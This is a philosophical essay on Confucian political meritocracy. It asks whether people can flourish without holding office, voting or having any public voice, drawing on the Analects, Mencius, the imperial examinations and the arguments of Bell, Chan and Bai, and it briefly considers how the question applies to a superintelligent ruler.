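# Confucian political meritocracy and the claim that a good life does not require a share in ruling

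## What political meritocracy is and what it means to take part in government

Political meritocracy is the idea that people of superior ability and virtue should govern, and that a state should have some deliberate way of finding them. Confucius and his successors defended versions of it in ancient China, and in the past two decades a group of philosophers has revived it as an alternative or a supplement to electoral democracy. Much of the dispute is about whether able rulers make better decisions when they are chosen by something other than a popular vote. Another question is whether, even if they govern well, other people lose something by not governing. Confucian defenders of meritocracy hold that a person can live well without a share in ruling, through family, work and self-cultivation, the lifelong practice of forming one's character through learning, ritual and relationships. The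 English philosopher John Stuart Mill, by contrast, held that even a perfect despot would stunt the people under him.

### Political meritocracy and the other kind

Landa and Pevnick's survey of the recent literature, *Political Meritocracy and Democracy* (2025), gives the broadest definition, that political institutions should aim to empower the people who are particularly well suited to rule. In *Meritocracy Is a Good Thing* (2012), the political theorist Daniel Bell required that leaders have above-average ability and virtue and that a selection mechanism be designed to choose such leaders. This excludes a kingdom that happens to inherit a wise king, as well as a state that tries to select good officials but keeps failing. In *Vertical Democratic Meritocracy in China* (2018), Bell loosened the definition to require only that the system aim to select and promote such officials, and he conceded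 a large gap between that ideal and Chinese practice.

Elections complicate the definition, since a voter who picks the most capable candidate is also selecting for merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) finds no obvious dividing line between democracy and political meritocracy, because every modern democracy tries to make some use of expertise. A political meritocracy differs in selecting leaders by means other than elections, or in addition to them. These include written examinations, reviews of past performance, appointment by experienced officials, and extra votes for the educated, which Mill favoured. Western philosophers often call such systems "epistocracies", from the Greek for knowledge, but in the Confucian tradition leaders should also have good character.

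In everyday use, "meritocracy" covers much more than government. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2025) defines it as a society that distributes positions of advantage and power according to merit, including jobs and university places as well as public office. Arguments about this wider ideal are often about whether talented people deserve their high salaries if they did nothing to deserve their talents. That objection largely doesn't apply to political meritocracy. Airline passengers want a competent pilot for their own sake, not to reward the pilot. Similarly, the usual case for able rulers rests, as Landa and Pevnick point out, on the benefit to society as a whole, so it does not matter whether the rulers earned their gifts.

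A person can believe that political office should follow merit without believing that incomes or non-political jobs should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Confucian tradition is largely concerned with government and does not hold that incomes or non-political jobs should follow merit, and Bell rejects distributing them that way. If political meritocracy is justified by the good of the governed, that justification has to be tested against their lives, including what they lose, if anything, by having no part in ruling.

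### The Chinese background

Before Confucius (551–479 BC), the word *junzi* meant a man of aristocratic family. Confucius used it for an exemplary person, someone whose ability and virtue fit him to lead regardless of his birth. Mencius (372–289 BC) and Xunzi (c. 310–c. 235 BC), his most important early successors, agreed with him that government exists to promote the well-being and virtue of the people, and that office should go to the virtuous and talented.

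Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about how to bring this about. Michael Puett, writing in Khanna and Szonyi's *Making Meritocracy* (2022), describes Mencius as hopeful about people and suspicious of institutions. Mencius held that everyone is born with the potential for goodness and that a sage is a person who has developed it fully, so a peasant could become one. He opposed any system that rewarded goodness with promotion, because people would then pursue the reward. Xunzi doubted that many people would improve without outside pressure. He wanted laws, rules and a bureaucracy with as many educated men as possible, so that government might go well even if none of them was a sage.

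Neither Mencius nor Xunzi applied the meritocratic principle fully to the throne. Mencius disliked hereditary monarchy but thought that Heaven had decreed it, while Xunzi defended it as a source of stability. Both saw the worthy man's usual role as advising and serving the ruler. Mencius's model was Yi Yin, a man of low birth who made himself a sage, taught the founder of a new dynasty how to rule, and served as his minister. Mencius hoped to do the same for the ruler of the state of Qi, but he failed and turned to teaching, as Confucius had.

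The duty to find and promote such men was called *shang xian*, "elevating the worthy". Confucians shared it with their rivals, including the followers of Mozi, who defended it on grounds of general benefit. *Between merit and pedigree*, a study of the concept, calls it one of the cornerstones of Chinese political ideology from the Warring States period (453–221 BC) onward.

The imperial examinations were the best-known institution for carrying out this duty. Inference's essay *The Chinese Civil Examinations* traces them with confidence to the Sui dynasty (581–618). The Sui began to recruit newcomers to government by written test, partly to weaken the great aristocratic families. Under the Song dynasty (960–1276), the examinations became the main and most respected route into office. Candidates explained passages from the classics, composed verse to strict rules, and wrote policy essays on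 matters such as taxation and water management. The system lasted until 1905.

The number of candidates grew far faster than the number of posts. About 20,000 men attempted the Song qualifying examinations in the early eleventh century and about 400,000 by the middle of the thirteenth. Inference gives about 2 million candidates at the local level for 1850, while historian Benjamin Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion* (2014) gives 4.5 million. Roughly one in a hundred succeeded. Most of the men who prepared for government therefore never governed and instead became teachers, doctors, editors, merchants, or managers of family estates and local welfare projects.

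The examination system was less open than is often thought. The rules excluded all women, along with monks, beggars, craftsmen, clerks and, at times, merchants. Early studies found that 49.5% of successful candidates in the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) had no official among their immediate forefathers in the male line. Later researchers objected that other relatives also mattered, and work on Qing-dynasty graduates found that a father's rank strongly affected his son's career. Elman (2013), in *The Civil Examination System in Late Imperial China, 1400–1900*, concludes that the state never aimed to turn peasants into officials, and that the bureaucracy remained dependent on the emperor, who made the final decisions in selection. The examinations are good evidence that a large state can recruit officials by test for centuries, but much weaker evidence about rule by the able at every level, because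 no examination chose the emperor.

### A means to a good life, or part of one

Flourishing, also called "the good life," means living a good human life. It is broader than feeling happy, since a cheerful person can still live badly. Joseph Chan, a political philosopher who defends a Confucian form of meritocracy, says the Confucian conception has three constituents: material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous social relationships. Sagehood is its highest good. Ruling is not on the list, though the list leaves open whether the relationships that matter include those between citizens or between a people and its government.

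A constituent of a good life is part of that life, not just a means to it. Money is a means. It buys food, medicine and free time, and someone who received all of these as gifts would lose little by having no money. Friendship is a constituent, because a rich man could hire people to keep him company, give him advice and help him move house, and still have no friends.

Political participation might be valuable for different reasons. If voting matters only because it produces good government, people who already have good government lose nothing by not voting. If taking part in public affairs trains a person's judgement and sympathy, as Mill thought, good government would not make up for missing that training, though another activity might, such as running a business or a temple committee. But if taking part is itself part of a good life, in the way that friendship is, nothing can replace it.

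Bell mostly sets this last possibility aside. In his *Introduction to The China Model* (2018), he notes that some philosophers think the rights to vote and run for office are valuable in themselves, and replies that others have vigorously contested their arguments. He adds that arguments from intrinsic value will not be very effective in China, because surveys show that East Asian citizens value democracy for its results. This is a reason to expect the arguments to fail to persuade people there, but it doesn't settle whether they are sound.

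Participation also takes time. In *Meritocracy and Democracy*, a blog post setting out Confucian objections to American-style democracy, Elstein observes that if voters choose even slightly better than a coin toss, 50,000 of them picked at random could decide a two-candidate election very accurately. Everyone else could spend the time caring for parents or children. This argument works only if voting is just a means to good decisions. If voting is also part of a good life, people who stay home give something up, even when they have good reason to.

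Another argument for the vote is that citizens may owe each other an equal say simply as equals, whether or not having it makes anyone's life better. Showing that people can live well without a vote would not refute this argument.

### Five levels of participation

Political participation is any share in collective decisions, and shares differ greatly in size. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Holding office, with authority over collective decisions, as a minister, legislator or magistrate has. This is what "ruling" means.
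2. Choosing or removing officeholders, usually by voting.
3. Being eligible for office: having a real chance of selection, by examination, appointment or election, whether or not one ever seeks it.
4. Advising and criticising those who govern, for instance by petition, in a public consultation or in print. Confucians use the word remonstrance for the duty to criticise a ruler or superior who does wrong.
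5. Having no public role, and living under decisions in which one has no part.

A person can have one of these shares in government without having the others. A scholar in Song China could sit the examinations but not vote, and his sister could do neither. Most adults in a democracy can vote, stand for office and criticise the government, but they never hold office. Confucians before the nineteenth century often called for open discussion and criticism of mistaken policies, but Bell observes that this was not a defence of elections or equal political rights. Bell himself rejects competitive elections for the highest leaders but supports democracy at the local level, and he wants people outside the political system to have the right to oversee and advise the government.

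The claim that flourishing does not require ruling can therefore be modest or radical. It is modest if it means only that a good life does not require holding office. Nearly everyone in a large state, democratic or not, never governs, and few democrats would say that their lives have failed. The claim becomes contentious once it extends to voting, because it then implies that people can live just as well with no power to dismiss the government. If it extends to eligibility, it implies that people can flourish even when the law bars them from office regardless of ability, as the examination rules barred women. If it also covers advice and criticism, it is radical, because it implies that a person can flourish with no public role at all.

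Evidence for the modest claim does not support the radical one. A potter who has never wanted office may live very well. But if he has the right to complain to the magistrate about the roads, and his son is studying for the examinations that lead into government, his case cannot show how people would live without that right or a way into government.

### Why the question arises for a superintelligence

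A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including governing. The definition covers only ability, so a system could meet it and still lack goodwill or good character.

Political meritocrats rank candidates by their fitness to rule, so a superintelligence that was reliably good as well as able would seem to rank above any person. Bell's basic idea, in a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, is that everybody should have an equal opportunity to be educated and to contribute to politics, but not everybody will turn out to have an equal capacity for political judgement. Few people reach high office in such a system, but in principle anyone might. No amount of study would let a human outperform a superintelligence, so nobody would be eligible on merit for any post it could fill. People could still share in government by choosing, removing,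 advising or criticising the superintelligence, but without those powers humanity would have no public role.

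## The Confucian case that a good life does not depend on governing

The main sources for what early Confucians thought about office are the *Analects*, which collects sayings and conversations of Confucius and his disciples, and the *Mencius*, which records Mencius's arguments with rulers, pupils and rivals. Joseph Chan observes in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) that the classical texts have no term equivalent to "the good life", so a modern reader has to piece the conception together from scattered remarks. Eno (2015) explains in his annotated translation, *The Analects of Confucius*, that modern scholars generally think Confucius's followers assembled the *Analects* over two to three centuries and that it reliably preserves few if any of his words. The *Analects* is therefore better evidence of what Confucians taught than of what Confucius believed.

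### What a good life contains

The texts support each of the three constituents on Chan's list: material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous social relationships.

Material well-being matters partly because hardship damages character. In passage 3A3 of Eno's translation, *Mencius* (2016), Mencius warns Duke Wen of Teng that common people who lack a secure livelihood also lack constancy of mind, and that a ruler who lets them fall into crime and then punishes them is entrapping them. He said a household should have mulberry trees so that people over fifty can wear silk, hens and sows so that people over seventy can eat meat, and enough land to keep a family of eight from hunger. A *junzi* could manage with less, and Confucius said he could find joy in coarse greens, water and a bent elbow for a pillow.

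Self-cultivation depends much less on other people's decisions than holding office does. A ruler can keep someone he dislikes out of office for life, but Confucius told his favourite disciple, Yan Hui, that *ren*, the humaneness Confucians treat as the central virtue, "proceeds from oneself". Yan Hui is the best example. Eno describes the Yan Hui of the *Analects* as silent, poor and free of political entanglements, yet a model of perfection.

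Mencius lists five relationships in 3A4. He says the legendary emperor Yao appointed a minister to teach people how to treat one another. Fathers and sons should feel affection, rulers and ministers should do right by each other, husbands and wives should keep to their separate roles, the young should give way to their elders, and friends should keep faith. A farmer who never goes near a court can have all of these relationships except that of ruler and minister.

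Sagehood, the highest good on Chan's account, is harder to reconcile with the claim that a good life does not depend on governing. Confucians generally reserved the word for legendary figures, many of them kings. Commenting on Analects 6.30, Eno says that a reader can take sagehood either as *ren* plus political achievements or as something separate that concerns using power well. If political achievement is part of sagehood, people who never hold power cannot reach the highest good. But by Mencius's time Confucians called Confucius a sage, though he never ruled a state, so at least some of them believed that a person could reach the highest good without ruling.

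### How family life trains character

In Analects 1.2 the disciple You Ruo calls filiality (children's devotion to their parents) and respect for elders the roots of *ren*. Confucius explained to other disciples why filiality is demanding. He told Ziyou that a son who looks after his parents without respect has done nothing special, since people feed their dogs and horses too. He told Zixia that keeping the right expression on one's face is harder than taking on the heavy chores and serving one's elders first at meals.

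Suppose an old man insists on walking to market alone. His son has to weigh the danger of a fall against his father's pride, and no rule will settle that. He has to notice what his father feels as well as what he needs, and hide his own irritation. He will have to do it again next week, for a father he didn't choose and cannot replace. In this way, family life can train judgement, care and responsibility in someone who never holds a public post. Eno points out that the early remarks on filiality concern sons, and that their authors seem to have assumed that only men mattered in public society. Family life would train daughters just as well.

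Mencius held that these habits reach beyond the household. In 7A15 he says that small children love their parents without being taught, that older ones respect their elders, and that all that remains is to extend those feelings to the rest of the world. He thought concern for strangers grows out of concern for one's family and remains weaker than it. When a follower of Mozi proposed love without distinctions, Mencius asked whether anyone truly loves a neighbour's child as much as a brother's.

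In Analects 2.21, someone asks Confucius why he does not take part in government. He quotes a line about being filial and friendly to one's brothers from the *Documents*, a collection of political texts that Confucians attributed to ancient sage kings. To apply this, he says, "is also to engage in government", so why make a special effort to do so? Taken at face value, the passage means that governing is the work of keeping human relationships in order, and anyone who does that at home already has a share in it. A grandmother who settles her sons' quarrel over a field, for example, is doing work that would otherwise fall to the magistrate.

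### What Mencius thought ruling was worth

In 7A20 Mencius names three things in which a *junzi* takes joy, and says both before and after listing them that "ruling as king of the world is not among them". The joys are having both parents alive and one's brothers free of trouble, having no cause for shame before Heaven or other people, and teaching the most talented of the young. His example is the highest office, so his point can't be only about minor posts.

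The next passage, 7A21, complicates this, because Mencius says there that a *junzi* does take joy in standing at the centre of the world and bringing peace to everyone in it, which sounds much like ruling. But he adds that the *junzi*'s nature lies elsewhere, in humanity, righteousness, ritual propriety and wisdom, and that great accomplishments do not increase it, nor does failure diminish it. Political success can therefore make a good man glad without making him better. This is a firmer basis for the Confucian case than the list of joys, because it explains why someone without office has not lost what matters most.

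In *Mencius* 7A35, a pupil asks what the sage emperor Shun would have done if his father had killed a man. Mencius answers that Shun would have let his minister arrest the father, since that was the minister's job. But then Shun would have thrown away the empire like a worn-out shoe, secretly carried his father off to the seashore, and lived there happily for the rest of his life. Mencius thought a man could be happier as a fugitive with his father than as an emperor without him. The story also exposes a weakness in the idea that family life prepares people for public duty, because Shun's devotion to his father denies justice to the dead man's family.

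In passage 3A4, Mencius argues about work with a follower of Xu Xing, who had come to Teng preaching the simple farming life. Xu taught that a worthy ruler should till the soil beside his people and cook his own meals, and that a ruler with full granaries was living off other people. Mencius asks the follower whether Xu weaves his own caps and forges his own ploughshare. The follower says that Xu trades grain for them because making them would interfere with his farming. Mencius replies that nobody can combine farming with ruling the world either. "Some labor with their minds, some labor with their strength," he says, and those who work with their minds keep order while the others feed them.

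In this argument, ruling is a burden. Mencius recalls that Yu, the hero who drained the great flood, spent eight years away from home and passed his own gate three times without going in. If relationships are part of a good life, Yu gave up some of his own good for other people's, while the farmers whose fields he drained lived at home with their families.

However, the division of labour shows only that most people cannot spend their working lives governing, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that they should have no say in how others govern. Xu Xing did not make his own pots, but he could inspect them before trading his grain for them, and go to another potter if they leaked. A farmer could in principle judge his rulers in the same way without giving up farming, as voters do.

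### Zeng Dian's wish, and keeping to one's post

In Analects 11.26, four disciples say what they would do if someone recognised their talents and gave them a position. Zilu says that within three years he could give courage and a sense of purpose to a state threatened by invasion and famine. Ran Qiu would make sure that the people of a small territory had enough to live on. Gongxi Hua would like to be a minor officer at court ceremonies. Zeng Dian puts down the zither he has been playing and says that in late spring he would go out with a crowd of young men and boys, bathe in the River Yi, stand in the wind on the rain dance stage, and come home singing. Confucius sighs deeply and says, "I am with Dian."

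When asked about high office, the disciple Zeng Dian describes an afternoon outdoors, and Confucius prefers his answer. The afternoon he wishes for is leisurely, but it is also full of music, ceremony and other people, most of them younger than he is. It therefore contains much of what Chan lists under relationships and self-cultivation. It also resembles the joy in teaching that Mencius describes in 7A20.

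Confucius's sigh is weak evidence that a good life does not depend on governing. He does not tell the other three disciples that they are wrong to want office. When Zeng Dian stays behind to ask about them, Confucius answers that each was only stating his heart's desire, and that he smiled at Zilu because Zilu had spoken without deference. Eno considers the whole story a late elaboration of shorter passages elsewhere in the *Analects*, and the closing conversation with Zeng Dian an even later addition.

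In Analects 8.14, Confucius says that someone who does not occupy a position "does not plan its governance". The saying appears again at 14.26, where the disciple Zeng Shen adds that a *junzi*'s thoughts do not stray beyond his position. On a strict reading, people without office should stay out of politics altogether, without even offering advice or criticism. Contentment with private life would then be a duty as well as a possibility.

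Confucius's own conduct makes the strict reading hard to accept. According to the *Analects*, he found out about the government of every state he visited. When a nobleman in the state of Qi assassinated his ruler, Confucius went to court and asked Duke Ai of Lu to act against the killer. The duke referred him to the three families who held power in Lu, and he asked them too. It is unclear what standing he had at court by then, but he plainly was not the official responsible for making war on Qi. The saying makes better sense as a rule that a person should not take over decisions that belong to someone else's office, though he may still have opinions about them and tell the officeholder what they are.

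### The dispute over Analects 2.21

Of these passages, 2.21 comes closest to saying that private life can take the place of office. In a blog post, *The meaning of Analects 2.21*, Bill Haines (2016) argues that Confucius was dodging the question and that the passage reveals nothing important about what he believed.

Haines assumes for the sake of argument that the conversation took place, and finds three clear suggestions in Confucius's reply. The first is that Confucius had no strong reason to seek office, although he had wanted it for much of his life. The second is that he was busy being a good son and brother, although his father had died when he was a small child, his mother was dead by the time he was about twenty-three, and his only known brother had probably died as well. The third is that a person with family virtues has less need to serve in government, although Confucius taught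 elsewhere that rulers should promote the virtuous to office. If he probably thought all three were false, he was unlikely to have been stating his real views.

Confucius had reasons to be evasive. The questioner is unnamed, which suggests an outsider, and may have been mocking him or finding out for the authorities whether he would cause trouble. An honest answer might have meant criticising the rulers of Lu. Confucius also did not always need people to believe his excuses. He once sent word to a visitor that he was too ill to receive him, then played his zither and sang so that the visitor would hear.

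Other scholars have found a serious doctrine in the reply. Roger Ames, whom Haines quotes, holds that the family is the ultimate source of political order, so most of what matters in people's political lives happens close to home. Erin Cline reads 2.21 as one of the clearest statements that filiality is the root of political order, and Edward Slingerland thinks Confucius meant to govern by perfecting himself and influencing others through his example. Haines replies that none of these theories explains why a virtuous man should stay out of government. Even if good families are the foundation of a good state, one more well-behaved son makes little difference to the state, whereas a virtuous minister might make a great difference. Haines compares the argument that family duty excuses a man from public duty to arguing that you need not pay your debts because you should be brave. The quotation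 in the reply does not help much, because the original document is lost and translators disagree about whether family virtues are displayed in government, influence it, or carry it out.

The objection about Confucius's dead parents is weaker than it seems because it treats the passage as a biographical record. One reader of the post replied that the compilers of the *Analects* recorded Confucius's words to teach others how a *junzi* behaves. If his followers kept the exchange for that purpose, or even made it up, they may have meant the lesson seriously regardless of what Confucius was doing at the time. But Haines's logical point does not depend on biography. Even if a good family life contributes something to public order, it does not follow that someone who could govern well has no reason to do so. The passage gives some support to the idea that ordinary people are already useful to the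 state, but very little to the idea that talented people may stay out of government.

### Confucius's search for office

Confucius himself sought a role in government. When he was about fifty, he and some of his followers tried and failed to restore power to the duke of Lu. He went into exile and, Eno writes, spent about fifteen years travelling from state to state in search of a ruler who would employ him. None gave him the role he wanted, and he returned to Lu near the end of his life to teach. When the disciple Zigong asked whether one should hide a precious stone in a box or find a good merchant and sell it, Confucius answered, "Sell it! Sell it!" and said he was waiting for a good price. He was also tempted by an invitation from a rebel, and when another disciple, Zilu, protested, he asked whether he was just a bitter gourd, to be hung on a string and never eaten. A gatekeeper had heard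 of him as the man who keeps trying to do what he knows can't be done.

Confucius's search for office is awkward for anyone who claims that he thought office unimportant, but he gives a reason for it in Analects 18.6. Two ploughmen tell Zilu he would do better to join the people who have withdrawn from the world. Confucius answers that he cannot live among birds and beasts, and that if the Way, the moral order of the ancient sages, prevailed in the world, he would not have to try to change it. So he wanted office because the world was in a bad state. Someone who wants office for that reason need not believe that holding it is part of everyone's good life, or even of his own, just as a doctor who works for years to be let into a town with plague need not believe that treating plague is part of a good life.

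Writers usually cite the next passage, 18.7, for a duty to serve. Zilu spends a night with an old man who has withdrawn from public life, and goes back the next day to find him gone. He declares, "It is unrighteous not to serve." He argues that because nobody may discard the relation between old and young, nobody may discard the relation between ruler and minister. This bears directly on the list of relationships in Mencius 3A4. If the tie between ruler and minister matters in the same way as the tie between father and son, then a man who refuses office has given up part of a good life.

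The speaker is Zilu, though, not Confucius. Eno suspects that a later editor added the speech because he was uncomfortable with the friendly portrait of the old man before it. Haines gives it more weight. He argues that if the speech is authentic, Zilu would have told Confucius about it and would not have preserved it if Confucius had disagreed. Either way, some early Confucians believed in a duty to serve and wanted to attribute that belief to Confucius's closest circle.

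Other passages make the duty to serve conditional. Confucius said that he and Yan Hui acted when rulers employed them and hid when rulers discarded them. In 8.13 he says that it is shameful to be poor and of low rank when the Way prevails in a state, and shameful to be rich and of high rank when it doesn't. This is a difficulty for modern defenders of meritocracy, who want to say that people can live well without office under good rulers. Many of the passages that praise private life were consolation for capable men under bad rulers, for whom there was honour in staying out of office. Under good rulers, according to 8.13, a capable man should be ashamed of having no office. The likely explanation is that a well-run state promotes able people, so a man who could have served but has no rank has probably neglected his learning or refused to help. It would be odd to apply this reasoning to a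 farmer who never had the talent to serve.

The *Great Learning*, a short text that Eno places in the late Warring States or Qin period, ties private virtue to government more systematically. It says that those in antiquity who wished to order their states first put their families in order, and to do that they first cultivated themselves. This makes self-cultivation a requirement for ordering a state. It does not follow that a person must order a state to cultivate himself, though people often read the passage as a series of steps that everyone ought to complete.

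The chain does show where Confucians thought self-cultivation was heading. In Analects 14.42 Zilu asks what makes a *junzi*, and Confucius tells him to cultivate respectful attentiveness. Zilu keeps asking whether that is all, and Confucius adds bringing comfort to others, then bringing comfort to the people as a whole, which even the sage emperors fell short of. This kind of self-cultivation is meant to benefit others as well as oneself, and some modern Confucians argue that it cannot be complete without political participation. Mencius was more open to self-cultivation without office. In 7A9 he says that the men of old bettered everyone in the world when rulers gave them a place at court, and only themselves when they had no appointment.

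### Confucius's complaints

Confucius advised his disciples not to worry if others failed to recognise them, but he did not always follow this advice himself. In Analects 14.35 he says, "No one recognizes me!" Eno explains that recognition here includes employment at court. Elsewhere Confucius laments that the signs of a new sage king have not appeared and that he is finished. If a man as virtuous as Confucius felt that his life lacked something because he had no office, perhaps holding office is part of a good life.

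Amy Olberding took up these laments in a 2013 article, *Confucius' Complaints and the Analects' Account of the Good Life*. In the passage Haines quotes from it, she reads even the reply in 2.21 as showing that Confucius, for all his learning, could contribute no more to government than any uneducated man who was good to his parents. Haines thinks even this is too generous, since Confucius had no living parents and so had fewer chances to be filial than most. On Olberding's reading, filial people do contribute to government, but a person trained to do much more has little reason to be satisfied with that.

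The complaints could express two kinds of regret. Confucius may have grieved for the people of the warring states, whom he believed he could have helped. That grief would be a sign of his virtue, and his own life could still have been a good one. Or he may have felt that his life was incomplete because his abilities had gone unused, as a trained singer might feel if she never performed. The *Analects* contains evidence for both. Right after saying that no one recognises him, he adds that he does not complain against Heaven or blame other people, and that perhaps Heaven recognises him. But he also says that a *junzi* worries about dying without a name that people praise, which is hard to describe as concern for the suffering of others.

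### A duty of the able

Together, the texts support the view that ruling is not one of the goods of life. None of the joys in 7A20 requires office, and a *junzi* keeps his humanity, righteousness, propriety and wisdom whether he governs an empire or fails to find a post. The texts also support a duty to serve, which falls on able people when a ruler will make decent use of them. The two views are consistent because a person can have a duty for the sake of others. Yu's duty to drain the flood, for example, kept him away from his family for eight years.

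The evidence is thinner for people with no prospect of office, whom modern meritocrats most need to discuss. Nearly all these conversations took place among teachers and young men preparing for government. When the disciple Fan Chi asked to learn about growing grain and vegetables, Confucius called him a small man after he had left, and said that if rulers loved ritual and right, the people would flock to them. He also said that the people can follow the Way but cannot be made to understand it. Mencius paid more attention to farmers and wanted them fed, clothed and taught how to treat one another, but he said little about how they saw their own lives.

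Confucius and Mencius never considered whether people could live well without a vote, since nobody around them had one. The men they held up as examples of a good life outside government also had considerable influence in public matters. Confucius and Mencius taught future officials, questioned rulers in person and told them when they were wrong. When Zilu asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to be willing to offend him. Their lives are good evidence that a person can flourish without ruling, but not that a person can flourish without any public voice.

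## How Bell, Chan and Bai justify government by the able

The contemporary philosophers Daniel Bell, Joseph Chan and Tongdong Bai draw on the Confucian tradition to argue that able and virtuous people should have more political power than others. None of them accepts that citizens have a basic right to an equal share of power, but they disagree about how much ordinary people should keep. Bell does not want competitive elections for China's top leaders. Chan supports elections, together with an unelected second chamber. Bai wants elected representatives to share power at the top with people selected for merit.

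### Bell's case against electing top leaders

Bell is a Canadian who taught for many years at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where many of China's future leaders study. His book *The China Model* (2015) begins with four flaws of electoral democracy, which he defines only as free and fair elections for a country's top rulers. He calls each flaw a tyranny and offers both a theoretical remedy and an existing alternative in Singapore or China for it.

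| Tyranny of | What goes wrong | Remedy in theory | Existing alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| the majority | Irrational or self-interested majorities oppress minorities and enact bad policies | Examinations that test voters' competence | Singapore's political meritocracy |
| the minority | Rich groups block useful change or lobby for themselves | A citizen body that excludes wealthy elites | China's political system |
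| the voting community | Voters put their own needs before those of foreigners and future generations | A government office that represents future generations | Singapore's president, who can veto policies that harm future generations |
| competitive individualists | Elections worsen conflict and disadvantage people who prefer harmony | Decisions by consensus | China's political system |

These are all complaints about results. A democrat could answer that one person, one vote is a fair procedure whatever its results. Bai, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Bell responds by asking why we don't just flip a coin. A coin toss would be equally fair to everyone, and we reject it because we care about getting good government. This shows that results matter, but not that only results matter. Someone could also reject the coin toss because it ignores what everyone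 thinks, whereas an election gives weight to each person's opinion.

It is also strange for a meritocrat to complain about the power of the rich. That power is a problem because it leaves ordinary people with too little influence, and a citizen body without wealthy members would give ordinary people more.

Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, adds that elections at the top would wreck the advantages of a system that promotes experienced people. A candidate with no political experience could win and make beginner's mistakes. Elected leaders also have to spend time raising money and repeating the same speech instead of thinking about policy, and they neglect the long term because they worry about the next election. Bell limits the argument to very large countries with a long meritocratic tradition and wide public support for the ideal, and says he would not apply it to Italy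 or Canada. Size matters to him because the leaders of China or the United States affect hundreds of millions of people, so a bad government there can do more damage than one in a small country. But a bad leader whom nobody can vote out can also do more damage in a large country.

The political scientist Andrew Nathan objected that Bell's theory assumes there are right and wrong decisions for good leaders to find. Bell replied in The National Interest's *Facts and Values* that even a more open China would need leaders with superior qualities. But when Luigi Caranti, one of his commentators in 2017, said that politics is about choosing goals as well as finding the means to them, Bell fully agreed about modern, peaceful and prosperous societies. In the 1980s and 1990s, he says, most people in China agreed that the government should reduce poverty through economic growth. Pollution and inequality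 have since made its priorities less obvious, so the public should help to set them. An official might know from experience how to clean up a river at the lowest cost, but that gives him no special authority on whether the people who live beside it should prefer clean water to jobs at the paper mill.

### Family before the polis

Bell says less about whether political participation is part of a good life. He remarks that philosophers contest the intrinsic value of voting. Jia Peitao, another of the 2017 commentators, argued that the right to vote may be an essential part of the good life for autonomous people who take responsibility for themselves. Bell replied that he could not argue against such different starting premises, except to repeat that most Chinese, according to surveys, do not value individual autonomy above everything else. This reply fits his method of working out a defensible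 account of the leading political ideas in a particular society, but like his other appeals to surveys, it does not settle whether Jia is right.

Bell's fullest treatment of the subject is the chapter "What's Wrong with Active Citizenship?" in *Beyond Liberal Democracy* (2006), which compares physical education in ancient Greece and China. According to Billioud's review *Bell Daniel A., Beyond Liberal Democracy* (2006), Bell argues that the Greeks' promotion of physical education gave rise to an ideal of active citizenship that remains unimaginable in Confucian societies. The ideal conflicts with an elitist view of politics and with a tradition that has always valued the family above the polis, the self-governing city.

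If this is right, it could explain why many people in East Asia might not miss an active public life. But people can put their families first and still want a say in government. Billioud also objects that Bell draws too neat a contrast between Confucianism and liberal democracy, since contemporary Confucian thinkers disagree widely about democracy. Bell points out, when discussing a different question, that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have all embraced electoral democracy. Voting every few years involves much less participation than the Greek ideal, but these countries show that a Confucian heritage is compatible with electing national leaders.

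In *Author's Response*, a reply to critics of his more recent work, Bell (2026) endorses the Confucian idea that the good life lies "partly, if not mainly," in compassionate and humane relationships that begin in the family and extend outward. He also endorses the Marxist idea that it involves realising one's creative talents, and he admits that the two ideas are in tension. Neither idea implies that everyone must hold office to live well. But a person whose main talent is for politics could hardly realise it without some public role, and Confucius may have been such a person.

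### What citizens keep in Bell's model

Bell summarises his model as democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle and meritocracy at the top. Villagers elect local leaders. Between the village and the capital, governments try out new policies and institutions, and the central government can extend the successful ones to the whole country. Officials reach the top through examinations, assessment by their peers and a good record at lower levels. Li Yuanchao, then head of the Communist Party department that selects senior officials, told Bell about one such appointment, which involved nominations, written and oral examinations, and inspections of the candidates' performance and virtue. Twelve ministers then decided, and the successful candidate needed the support of eight.

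Citizens therefore remain eligible for office, at least in principle, and Bell wants the ruling party to recruit from more social groups so that this eligibility is real in practice. Citizens can also advise and criticise the government. Bell favours public consultation and more freedom to speak and to form social organisations, though not ones that explicitly challenge the Party's rule. Citizens can vote only in local elections. A schoolteacher in Shandong could help choose her village head, criticise the minister of education and conceivably become minister herself, but she could not vote to remove the minister.

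In 2017 Bell wrote that widespread vote-buying had made him less confident in village elections, and that these elections need meritocratic checks. He added that higher levels of government may also need some democracy.

Bell used to favor a larger political role for citizens. In *Beyond Liberal Democracy* he proposed a national legislature with an elected lower house and an upper house of scholars selected by competitive examination. He gave up the plan because he came to believe that the elected house would overshadow the upper house.

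### Bell's concession on legitimacy

Bell discusses three dangers in any political meritocracy: rulers may abuse their power, the hierarchy may become rigid, and people outside the system may not accept it. He thinks China can deal with the first two without national elections. He concedes that the only remedy for the third is to let people take a larger part in politics and give them some way to explicitly consent to the system.

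In a sentence that Bai quotes in his review, Bell writes that "democracy may be necessary to legitimize meritocracy." He reaches this conclusion after considering other sources of legitimacy. Nationalism can become toxic if it feeds on resentment. Good performance wins support until the economy turns bad, and economic development has led people to demand democracy. People may come to value political meritocracy for its own sake, but those who fail to win promotion are likely to be unhappy.

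Bell suggests a referendum in which the Chinese people would vote on a more open form of political meritocracy, with greater freedom of speech and association but without one person, one vote for top leaders. A yes vote would settle the matter for a long period, which he put at fifty years in his book and thirty in a passage from 2017. He wanted enough time to recruit and train leaders without binding the people to the system forever.

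Bell developed doubts about his proposal. He had lived in Quebec during its two independence referendums and had found the debates deeper and broader than those before ordinary elections. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union changed his mind about how well voters handle constitutional questions. He now thinks that voters in a Chinese referendum might first have to pass a simple multiple-choice test set by independent experts. He accepts that this could make the result less democratically legitimate.

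The length of the mandate is a further difficulty. If the voting age were eighteen and the mandate lasted fifty years, by its final year nobody under sixty-seven would have voted on it. Most people living under the system would be relying on consent that their parents or grandparents had given.

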